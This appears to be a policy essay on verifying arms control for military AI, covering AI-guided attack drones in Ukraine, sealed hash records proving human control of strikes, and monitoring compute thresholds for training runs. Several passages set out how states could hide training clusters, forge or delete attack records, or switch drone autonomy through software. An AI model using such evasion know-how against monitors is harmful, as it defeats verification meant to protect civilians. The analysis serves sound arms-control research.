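| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Some agreements, with narrow bans or intrusive inspections |
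| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953 | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last type a "dead zone" because inspectors would need to look closely, which would reveal too much.

Long-range missiles are an example of a technology that became easier to control. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on them. But the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space rockets, so the Americans asked for extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles were in hardened silos, while the space programme used larger, liquid-fuelled rockets at well-known launch sites, so American intelligence could tell them apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits in 1972.

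Biotechnology became harder to control. In 1925 states banned the use of biological weapons in war, which others had some chance of observing. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also banned possession, although many industries use similar equipment to what a weapons programme would need, and that equipment can also produce vaccines. The convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as support for their theory because nobody can verify compliance. This is reasonable if the theory is about checking agreements, but if it is about whether states reach agreements at all, counting a treaty with over 180 members in its favour weakens it somewhat.

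There are also few cases, particularly of the type with the best prospects. Vaynman and Volpe rated the cases themselves, although they published their rules and case histories, so others can challenge individual judgements. Their best evidence comes from comparing two sets of talks in 1978 and 1979, when the Carter administration sought limits on both long-range missiles and anti-satellite weapons. It signed SALT II in June 1979, but the satellite talks stalled, partly because the Soviet Union wanted the Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. The same governments took part in both, so relations between them can't fully explain the different outcomes.

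Vaynman and Volpe ask whether a weapon looks like something civilian, but inspectors may also need to make other distinctions. Nobody would have mistaken an SS-20 for a civilian product, but the inspectors at Votkinsk had to tell two missiles apart. Vaynman and Volpe also rate air-defence systems, including Patriot, as easy to recognise, but an observer who recognises a Patriot battery still cannot see whether it is in automatic mode.

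### Three military AI systems

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI as a whole to fall in the dead zone. Their dataset supports this only indirectly, because it leaves out components, guidance packages, support systems and means of production. In their appendix, they quickly rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used, but warn that including such technologies in the dataset would overstate the effect of technology, because states have had little reason to limit them. The placements below are therefore extrapolations.

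| System | Distinguishability | Integration | Likely place | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target-recommendation service | Low | High | Dead zone | Fairly high |
| Drone guidance module | Low for its software, higher for an armed drone | Probably high | Probably the dead zone | Moderate |
| Large training cluster | High for its size, low for its purpose | High | Depends on the rule | High for a rule about purpose, lower for one about size |

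A target-recommendation service such as Lavender runs on ordinary computers and works much like commercial software that ranks customers or detects fraud. An inspector could recognise its purpose from the data and the wording of its outputs, but these would also reveal whom the army was watching and how. A government could also rename the outputs before a visit and restore the original names afterwards. It is hard to think of a check that would avoid both problems.

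The guidance module is a physical object, so inspectors could count modules or take one apart. Its camera and processor may be the same as those in a civilian drone that follows a cyclist, and its software may matter more than either. Examining that software could show an enemy which camouflage defeats it. But if an army used a separate module for each type of drone, inspecting one would reveal less about the others. The module might then be comparable to nuclear technology, a niche technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart but which states have allowed others to inspect. Checking a drone whose autonomy depends on a software setting is a separate problem.

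A large training cluster is easier to find than either of these, because it needs a big building, a lot of electricity and cooling. From outside, nobody can tell whether it is training a chatbot or a military planner, and often the same model could serve as both. A ban on training military models would therefore be very hard to check. A limit on the size of clusters, whatever their purpose, would be more like the naval treaty of 1922, which limited the tonnage of battleships and had no inspections. But a warship's tonnage is a better guide to its military value than a cluster's size is to the capability of the models it trains, and developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing. States have also discussed how they might monitor computing clusters without exposing what runs on them.

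### Physical measurements for AI

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory use the SS-20 case to argue that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector. They are right that no measurement can show that an AI system will behave safely, but the comparison is uneven, because the neutron detector did not show how the Soviet Union would behave either. It showed whether a canister gave a reading like that of one warhead, which is much easier to establish, and the negotiators had arranged the rules so that this was useful to know. Inspectors can make the equivalent measurement for AI by checking for something that accompanies a banned system, such as the number of specialised chips in a building or the presence of a processor in a missile.

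The weak point of such inspections is the link between what inspectors measure and what the rule is meant to prevent. Nobody could turn an SS-25 into an SS-20 overnight, so an inspection's findings were still useful after the inspectors left, but an engineer can replace a drone's software in minutes without changing its weight, shape or electricity use. Fujimoto and Benz's claim is therefore right for rules on how software behaves but too strong for rules on hardware.

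They partly accept this, since they propose measuring the computing power that states use for military AI. They hypothesise that computing power correlates more closely with risk in military systems than in general ones, and they call for research to test this. There are reasons to doubt it. A small image recogniser can guide a lethal drone, and the danger of a program that ranks targets depends heavily on how many civilian deaths commanders will accept. The hypothesis is more plausible for large models that plan operations or advise a headquarters.

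Another option, suggested by Vaynman and Volpe, is to limit what states do with a technology instead of what they own. Other states could then look for the effects of an action without inspecting the software. This works best for actions that leave clear traces, such as an attack on a satellite. However, nobody can respond until the damage is done. A ban on machines choosing targets would also be hard to enforce this way, because a crater looks the same whether a person or a program chose where to strike.

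### Political interest

Many students of arms control think that technology matters less than whether governments want an agreement. The INF Treaty's history is good evidence for this view. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in November 1983, and there were no negotiations in 1984. In October 1986, the Soviet Union, now led by Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted intrusive inspections in principle, although the SS-20 was no easier to inspect than it had been in 1983. The two countries signed the treaty 14 months later.

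Powerful states can also impose inspections on weaker ones despite the trade-off between checking and secrecy. After the First World War, the victors sent inspectors into German factories, and Germany had to accept the exposure because it had lost. But many of the factories could make both civilian and military goods, so military work could still be disguised. Vaynman and Volpe cite the historian Richard Shuster's finding that the company Rheinmetall built artillery under the guise of railway work.

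The expiry of New START also supports the political view, since long-range missiles were still among the easiest weapons to count. A good device for measuring AI would therefore not produce an agreement by itself. But if the United States and China came to want limits on target-recommendation software, they would still need something inspectors could check without seeing the intelligence the software uses.

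Vaynman and Volpe argue that technology narrows the range of possible agreements, other things being equal, but does not settle the outcome alone. The anti-satellite talks of 1978 and 1979 support this argument. The failure of further anti-satellite talks between 1987 and 1989, while the INF inspections were succeeding, is less clear evidence. The Reagan administration blamed the difficulty of verification, but it was also developing space-based missile defences, which a strict ban on anti-satellite weapons could have restricted.

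Inspections under the INF Treaty stopped in 2001, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of building a new cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range the treaty banned. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign officers, but the Americans stayed away, arguing that seeing a parked missile would not show how far it could fly. The two governments never agreed on a test of its range. The Trump administration also objected that the treaty did not bind China, and it withdrew that August.

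## Drones whose autonomy is a software setting, and proposals to verify human control

An agreement requiring a human decision behind every attack would have to cover small drones, because Ukraine and Russia use them in enormous numbers. Weighing or X-raying such a drone would not show whether a person or software chooses its targets, since that can depend on which program is running. In 2013 two physicists suggested using sealed records of who authorised each attack to check the attacks instead of the drone.

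### From the pilot's mark to the impact

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a small quadcopter carrying explosives. Its pilot steers by a live picture from the drone's camera, so soldiers call it a first-person-view (FPV) drone. The picture and the steering commands usually travel by radio, which both armies jam. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report based on dozens of interviews, describes portable jammers that block signals within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable target, so the pilot loses contact with the drone just before it reaches the target.

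Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack alone. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module for this, with a camera and a small computer, for $50 to $100. The pilot flies towards the target, finds it in an enlarged part of the picture and flips a switch. A red square appears around the target, and the software takes over the controls. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps adjusting the target's outline as it moves. The software doesn't need the radio link, but while the link lasts, pilots using some of these systems can still correct the course or take back control.

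The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on warehouses near the Russian border. Jammers had stopped two ordinary drones, so a pilot called Lipa tried a Bumblebee, made by a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Lipa and his navigator picked out a building and checked it against a map, and Lipa toggled a switch. The Bumblebee lost its connection on the way down but still hit the wall.

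Pilots can now hand over control to the software from much further away. The module from NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, could at first guide a drone over the last 400 metres to its target, and by summer 2025 over the last 2,000. At 70 miles an hour, about the top speed of a small quadcopter, 400 metres takes 13 seconds and 2,000 metres takes 64. If the link fails just after a handover at 2,000 metres, nobody can call off the attack during the remaining flight of about a minute, even if a bus stops beside the target.

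The pilot's mark may also be less exact than a red square suggests. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot called Mex said that his system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that it would adjust a mark he had set from two or three kilometres away. This is harmless if there is only one vehicle on the road, but if two are close together, the software may in effect be choosing between them.

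### How many drones have it

Terminal guidance was rare in 2024. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones that year and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, equal to about 0.5 percent of that total. By the end of 2025, NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules. The trade site DroneXL (2026) says guidance was already standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet in October 2025, but The New York Times found two months later that drones under full human control were still far more abundant. The Times account is more plausible for late 2025 because 50,000 modules would equip only a few percent of a year's drones, although NORDA had many competitors.

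Use has grown quickly since then. In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but this figure doesn't show what share of all strikes used guidance. The ministry had just tested systems from seven companies against moving targets, and six passed, according to the OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026). The ministry's stated aim, in *Smart weapons*, is to put computer vision and AI on every drone at the front.

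The technology has also spread to other kinds of drone. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, fixed-wing drones with AI targeting began hitting supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Varenikova (2026) counted dozens of AI-assisted interceptions of Shahed-type attack drones between November and June.

Some drones avoid radio jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that these now make up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The head of The Fourth Law argues in EMPR's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal* that a shortage of fibre is pushing units towards autonomous guidance, which his company sells. The balance between cable and autonomous guidance matters for arms control because an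 army with plenty of cable can keep a pilot in control until impact with little loss of effectiveness, whereas an army without it would miss many targets it could otherwise hit.

Russia uses similar systems. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that the developers of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, announced serial production in May 2025 and said that it strikes by itself once an operator has chosen the target. On 2 December 2026 Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but this doesn't show that the drones over Kyiv used that function.

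### Hit rates and who supplied them

The most widely quoted figures come from CSIS's interviews with people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed that autonomous navigation raised the mission success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. CSIS summarises this as a three- to fourfold increase, though the ranges work out to anywhere from 3.5 to 8 times. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30–50 percent of the time without guidance, so their success rate would come closer to doubling.

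Manufacturers report similar results. A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, quoted in the same New York Times article, gave a direct-hit rate of over 70 percent. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, said in Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* that the company's system made strikes two to four times as effective and raised costs by about 10 percent. If he is right, each hit costs about 28 to 55 percent of what it did before.

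Soldiers' reports vary more. According to RBC-Ukraine, one unit tested The Fourth Law's module and hit the target in all of the first ten launches. A pilot from another unit, the Nemesis brigade, said about half of its first 20 combat strikes succeeded. These samples are small, but if both units had the same true hit rate, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Hitting targets was probably easier in the tests than in combat.

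All these figures come from people who make the modules or fight with them, and nobody independent has checked the main ones. Defence Matters notes that nobody has published a false-lock rate for The Fourth Law's module, meaning how often it locks onto the wrong thing. That rate would be a better measure of danger to civilians than the hit rate, which may count a drone that destroys the wrong truck as a success.

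### One drone with several settings

A speaker at the CSIS event published as *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* called the FPV drone a "universal platform" because soldiers can turn the same frame into a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by changing what they attach to it. Its autonomy can also be changed, through software. A pilot can fly the drone all the way or let the software follow a marked target. With another program, the same drone could search for targets by itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon, though it might look exactly the same.

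Much of the software for that last setting already exists. The Bumblebee draws green squares around soldiers, bunkers and vehicles on the pilot's screen, often before the pilot has noticed them. The company ZIR System makes a module, about the size of a bar of soap, that detects tanks and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans. The company is working on a version that would search a chosen zone and attack what it finds, all without communications.

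Letting the program attack what it has highlighted might take little extra code, but making it do so reliably is much harder. Technicians who worked with these drones told The New York Times in 2025 that the drones were brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. The reported gains came from drones that followed a target someone had marked, so a ban on drones searching for their own targets would have done little to weaken Ukraine at the time.

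Wood and colleagues place last-stretch targeting and full autonomy in separate classes, but a software update can move a drone from one class to the other. Similarly, Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that loitering munitions may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed attacks depending on the mission.

An inspector could still learn something from a drone, as the table shows.

| Evidence | What an inspector could conclude | What would remain unknown |
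| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera and processor | The drone has the hardware for guidance | Which functions its owner uses |
| Radio or cable | A pilot can control it | Whether it can attack without a pilot |
| A copy of its software | What that copy can do, after long study | What soldiers will install next week |
| Wreckage or video of the impact | What the drone hit | Who or what chose the target |

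Russian analysts who examined captured Bumblebee drones identified high-quality chips and concluded that the drones could fly complex routes in radio silence without a pilot. But one of them wrote that the Bumblebee's use so far had not revealed its full capabilities. An inspector with the owner's cooperation would learn more, though probably not enough to verify human control. Ukrainian companies encrypt their onboard software so that Russia cannot copy it, and Bumblebee teams could download new versions remotely.

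### Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, anticipated most of this difficulty. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign for limits on such weapons. They argued that a software switch might make a weapon fully autonomous if it can already find and track targets, and that it is virtually impossible to prove that no such switch exists. They therefore proposed to verify that a person had controlled each attack. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, wrote that a requirement for human control may be practical to verify even if a ban on autonomous weapons "as such" is not.

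The proposal relies on a hash, a short string of fixed length that a program calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a different one. With a good hash function, nobody can work back from the hash to the file, or make a second file with the same hash. Researchers have broken some older functions, so a treaty would have to let its members replace the one they use.

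For each attack, the scheme would work as follows:

1. An operator and a commander, who may be the same person, identify themselves with physical keys. The weapon does not work without them.
2. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands and the codes from the keys. The stretch up to and including the order to attack becomes the official record, which the state keeps.
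3. A device at the control station stores the record's hash with the exact time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because everyone may know how its hardware and software work.
4. The hash and time also go to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fires. The order has to come before the shot.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check the boxes and copy the hashes and times.
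6. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the record and calculates its hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the record since the attack.

The seal is therefore immediate, but the treaty organisation receives the hash only at the next visit. A state could send each hash as soon as it is made, which would leave less time to tamper with a box. But doing so would also give the organisation, and anyone who broke into its computers, a running count of the state's attacks.

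Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some defensive systems that have to react faster than people can, provided that humans supervise them. Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles might qualify. Interceptor drones aimed at Shaheds are less likely to qualify, because people piloted such interceptors before they had AI, which suggests that human reactions are fast enough.

Parts of this already exist in Ukraine for other reasons. VGI-9, a widely used targeting system, requires a PIN before each mission. The Bumblebee's developers logged and analysed data from combat flights. Units earn points for confirmed hits, plus an extra point if the drone had a guidance system, and can exchange them for equipment. Armies can evidently collect records of small-drone attacks on a large scale, although the points give units a reason to document successes more carefully than mistakes.

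### How many records to open

Inspectors could not study every attack. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026) puts the number of Russian targets that Ukrainian drones hit in June 2026 at more than 200,000. Gubrud suggests that, besides investigating suspicious events, the organisation might open a quota of records at random. Suppose that a fraction f of attacks broke the rule and that inspectors open n records. As with the missile canisters opened at Votkinsk, the chance of finding at least one violation is

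1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of attacks broke the rule and inspectors opened 300 records, this would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent.

| Attacks that broke the rule | 30 records | 300 records | 3,000 records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 96% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The number of records inspectors need to audit hardly depends on the number of attacks, as long as attacks far outnumber audits. If each record took an hour to study, two inspectors could study 300 in about a month. But if 0.1 percent of 200,000 attacks a month were violations, 200 attacks would take place without human control, and 300 audits would probably miss all of them. Random audits are good at revealing a common practice, but to find a single violation, investigators would need a specific reason to examine that attack.

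The calculation rests on several assumptions, most importantly that every attack leaves a record. Suppose that 1 percent of attacks break the rule but the army records only a tenth of those. Violations then make up about 0.1 percent of the files, and the chance that 300 audits find one falls from 95 percent to 26 percent. If the army records none of the violations, the chance is zero, however many files the inspectors open.

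The files also have to be chosen at random, and the state must not know which ones before it seals the records. Finally, inspectors have to recognise a violation when they see one. If they recognise only half, they need to check about 600 records for the same 95 percent.

Inspectors could reduce the problem of unrecorded attacks by choosing attacks from a list compiled by the side that was hit, then asking the army accused of them for the matching records. The side under attack usually knows when and where drones hit it, and journalists and satellites provide further evidence. A missing record would itself be suspicious. But an enemy could invent attacks or blame the wrong army, so each entry would need some independent support.

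### Secrecy

Governments might refuse the scheme because records of attacks contain military secrets. Gubrud and Altmann reply that the state keeps the records and that a stolen database of hashes would contain only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, but the times stored with them would show how often and at what hours each control station attacked. Collecting the times months later would make them less useful to an enemy.

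Opening a record reveals more, including what the camera could see and how the software presented it. Gubrud and Altmann would let the state disclose only selected details. It could, for instance, seal the video, the commands and the key codes under separate hashes and show only the codes. The codes would prove that a keyholder had taken part, but an inspector would need the video to judge whether that person had looked at the target. Soviet warheads posed a similar trade-off between secrecy and verification, but there is no obvious equivalent here of the neutron detector.

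### Lost drones and missing records

Gubrud and Altmann had in mind armed vehicles that return after firing a weapon, so that inspectors can read the box on board. An FPV drone destroys both itself and its box. A second tamper-proof device would also add noticeably to the price of a drone whose guidance module costs $50 to $100. But the box at the control station survives, and it holds the evidence of the human decision. Jamming need not interfere with that evidence, because the pilot marks the target while the link still works. The drone could send back a confirmation at that moment, before it continues autonomously.

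The surviving box would show what the pilot marked but not what the drone hit a minute later. Ukrainian units sometimes film the impact from another drone, as they did in Lipa's attack, and an army could add that footage to the record.

War also destroys control stations and hard drives, so some records will be missing for innocent reasons. If 5 percent were lost this way, inspectors auditing 300 records would expect about 15 gaps, give or take four. If another 1 percent recorded violations and the army deleted them, that would add only about three gaps, too few to stand out. A treaty would therefore need strict rules on backup copies, and perhaps a limit on missing records, with a fuller investigation of any state that exceeded it.

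### False records and careless approval

A hash proves that a record has not changed since it was sealed, but a record that was false from the start also gets a valid hash. Gubrud and Altmann hoped to make forgery difficult by combining video, commands and identity codes. This safeguard is weaker than it was in 2013, because AI can now produce convincing video of a person at a console. Checking the times still helps, since the false record would have to exist before the weapon fired. Open hardware would make it harder to feed the glass box a fake picture. Large-scale fraud would also involve many soldiers, and the proposed treaty would require them to report violations.

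Gubrud and Altmann also expected testing to expose secret programmes, because powerful autonomous weapons need a lot of it. This may hold for swarms meant to attack major weapon systems, but the argument is weaker for small drones. NORDA's 2025 demonstration of its guidance against a moving vehicle needed only a car, a van and some farmland, and an observer on the road could not have told whether a person or a program had picked the car as the target.

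The hardest case for verification is an accurate record of a person who approved an attack without thinking. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's own recognition, and otherwise to hold fire. Read strictly, this would rule out attacking a soldier whom the pilot noticed only because the software had drawn a green square, unless the commander could then confirm from the picture that the target was a soldier. They would also require the operator to take an unmistakable action for each attack.

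Records could expose the worst practices. If a pilot approved 30 targets in ten minutes, the records would show an average of 20 seconds for each, about as long as officers reportedly spent on some of Lavender's names. But 20 seconds may be plenty for a tank in an open field and far too little for a van in a town. Inspectors would therefore have to consider what was on the screen as well as the time taken, and they would sometimes disagree. As with headquarters staff, an army could test its pilots by planting wrong targets in exercises.

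Any government could begin keeping sealed records without a treaty. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that a human still decides whether to carry out each strike, but outsiders currently cannot check this. If the ministry deposited hashes of its records with a neutral body, it could later support the claim, at least for the attacks it had recorded, without showing anyone its software.

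## A proposed US-Chinese limit on undeclared AI training runs

Large data centres are much easier to find than the settings of a drone's software, so some proposals for AI arms control focus on the computers that train models. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through one such proposed agreement between the United States and China. It would ban any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on the chips it covers, unless the country declared the run in advance and let monitors follow it.

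Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, offers the proposal as a demanding test case, not a finished plan. Both countries could keep training more powerful models, and each would get warning of the other's largest projects. Daley thinks they might want this if the alternative is an expensive emergency response to a rival's surprise. But a government that expected a short lead to become permanent would gain from secrecy and have little reason to sign. Daley assumes that the two governments share an interest in warning, without trying to show it.

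### Which models the rule would cover

A common rule of thumb estimates the training compute of a language model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of data it trains on, such as fragments of words. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

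The leading companies rarely publish the sizes of their models, so the table uses assumed figures for a frontier model, which uses 1 trillion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. The drone's image recogniser has 10 million parameters and trains on 800,000 pictures, about as many frames as the developers of South Korea's Cheongeom missile used. Each picture counts as 400 tokens and is used 100 times, for a total of 32 billion tokens.

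| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier language model | 10^12 | 3 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Adapting that model to military documents | 10^12 | 10^9 | 6 × 10^21 |
| Image recogniser for a drone | 10^7 | 3.2 × 10^10 | 1.9 × 10^18 |

Training the frontier model takes nearly 100 million times as much computation as training the drone's recogniser. Daley does not specify a threshold, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in other proposals. Four of these would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The lowest monitoring threshold is 10^22 operations, about 5,000 times what the recogniser needs. The rule of thumb can be off by several times for image recognisers, but even a hundredfold error would leave the drone's recogniser far below every threshold.

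A single modern AI chip could train the recogniser in under an hour and a half. Daley's rule would therefore not cover drones that choose their own targets, and probably not programs that score people on their calling patterns. It would cover the general models that a headquarters might consult in a crisis, but only when a company first trains them. Adapting such a model to a billion tokens of military text, equivalent to several thousand books, would also fall below the lowest limit, according to the estimate in the table's second row.

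The rule would spare monitors from having to decide whether a model was military. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, gives the example of a customer-support model that could be cheaply adapted for intelligence analysis.

### What monitors could see

**Chips.** The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest features. Monitors could therefore count new chips as they leave the factories. Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think much of the rest could be traced with more work, but that roughly a million chips would remain untraced.

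A cluster of 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, draws about 10 megawatts. It needs cooling equipment that is conspicuously large for the building, so satellites can usually detect the cluster.

Monitors inside a declared data centre could measure the traffic between chips and to the outside world. Some chips could also produce signed records of their use, and any alteration to a record would invalidate its signature.

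In Daley's case, laboratories, cloud companies and data-centre operators would have to produce tamper-evident records under their own country's law. A technical secretariat run by both governments would receive only narrowly specified reports of chip use and compare them with the chip counts and other evidence. If these did not match, the secretariat could ask for access to a site under agreed conditions. The governments would agree in advance what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

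Koopmanschap and Barten expect undeclared clusters to be the weak point, because small ones look like ordinary buildings. How much this matters depends on the threshold. The next table assumes that an H100 can do 10^15 operations a second and that a training run achieves 40 percent of this.

| Hidden cluster | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | How easy it is to find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
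| 100 H100s | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | Fits in a shipping container |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | Has cooling like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | Usually visible to satellites |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | Difficult to conceal |

With a threshold of 10^26, monitors could mostly ignore clusters too small for satellites to recognise, but at 10^24 a cluster with cooling like a hotel's could break the rule in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence for the boundary at 10,000 chips is thin. It comes mainly from one program for classifying satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a cluster could make their job harder.

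*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests ways to search without satellites, such as checking the records of companies that supply data centres and inspecting suspicious sites. But it predicts that well-guarded secret facilities, such as underwater ones, would be hard to find this way. A country could also divide one run among many small clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in such distributed training makes it risky to exempt small clusters from monitoring.

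The problem in the bottom row of the table is timing. A cluster of 100,000 chips would pass 10^25 operations in three days, so a monthly report could arrive long after the model was finished and copied. Daley therefore wants continuous reports during training and a quick way to challenge a suspicious run.

### How familiar problems compound

Daley starts from Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between checking and secrecy. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From the same information, monitors could work out how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work.

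He adds that such problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying allows less access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians and officials in the other country can use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and so renews the fear of spying.

Better analysis can get more useful information from the same data, but it can also extract more secrets. Suppose that a Chinese laboratory reports only the total use of its chips each week. If the figure jumps in March and falls in June, an American analyst could guess that a new model is ready and check the guess against satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use. The laboratory also has to consider what future software may find in reports the secretariat has stored. It may therefore want to report less as analysis improves, even if nobody has misused the data so far.

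This is a plausible account of how talks could fail, but Daley has no evidence of how strong the effect is. The effect is not inevitable, since the neutron detector used on Soviet missiles revealed little beyond what inspectors needed. Training runs are harder to verify because no single measurement distinguishes a permitted run from a banned one.

### Three inspections or seven

Daley's main historical example is the attempt between 1958 and 1963 to ban all nuclear tests. Monitors could detect most explosions in the air or the sea from abroad, but an underground test shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. When monitors could not tell the two apart, the United States wanted to send inspectors to the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that more than three inspections a year would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

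The United States at first asked for about 20 inspections a year. President Kennedy (1963) explained in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that it had come down to between eight and ten by the end of 1962. He was correcting the Soviet belief that an American ambassador had offered two to four. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* records a further reduction to seven in February 1963, when the Soviet Union would still accept only two or three.

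A calculation shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Richards and Zavales (1996) report in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that by 1962 American researchers expected 10 to 15 fairly large seismic events in the Soviet Union to remain unidentified each year. Suppose there are 15 and inspectors choose among them at random.

| Secret tests among the 15 events | Chance of inspecting at least one, with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
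| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 47% |
| 3 | 52% | 88% |

Inspectors would probably do better than this, since they would pick the most suspicious events. But no seismologist could say whether a 20 percent chance of exposure would deter the Soviet Union, or whether it would take 47 percent. That depends on how much a government would lose if caught and how much one secret test would help it.

Daley cites Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (2003), a history of the test-ban debates from Eisenhower to Clinton, for the general point that whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgement. Instruments have known limits and false-alarm rates, which narrow the range of reasonable answers, but politicians decide how much risk to accept within that range.

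People could also use real uncertainty to support a position they already held. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. An official panel thought a factor of ten was more likely. Opponents of a test ban could stress the largest factor, while supporters could reply that digging such a cavity in secret would be very hard. The United States had trouble doing it even in the open. By 1965 it had spent more than the $3.2 million it had planned for a small test's cavity, without starting construction.

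Some of the technical estimates were badly wrong too. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. In March 1963 the Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that better seismology had made the American demand look unwarranted, and by the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number of such earthquakes was close to zero. So the dispute over inspections was partly about facts that nobody yet knew, and more research would have narrowed it.

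In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then agreed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could monitor from outside each other's territory. They left out underground tests, and over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of them. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963.

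This history fits only part of Daley's argument. Fear of spying limited access, and the remaining doubt helped opponents in Congress. But American demands fell from 20 inspections to seven as the science improved, whereas under his feedback loop they would have risen. Better seismology also exposed less unrelated information than better analysis of computing records would, because a distant seismometer reveals very little about a country except how the ground moves.

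Similar arguments returned in the 1980s, when the two superpowers renegotiated the checks for two treaties limiting the size of underground explosions. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) concludes that people misused technical arguments for political ends in those talks too. The talks still produced new procedures and changed minds about whether the Soviet Union had complied.

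### Separating proof of compliance from other secrets

Daley calls his main remedy "filterability". Monitoring should separate the proof that a country is complying from everything else the data might reveal, and the inspected country should be able to check what monitors have collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore anything else they see would not be enough.

The narrowest possible report is a yes or no answer to whether any undeclared run exceeded the threshold. But if monitors could ask repeatedly and vary the threshold, they could soon estimate the size of a secret run, because 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one possibility among about a million. The countries would have to fix the questions in advance and test what the combined answers revealed.

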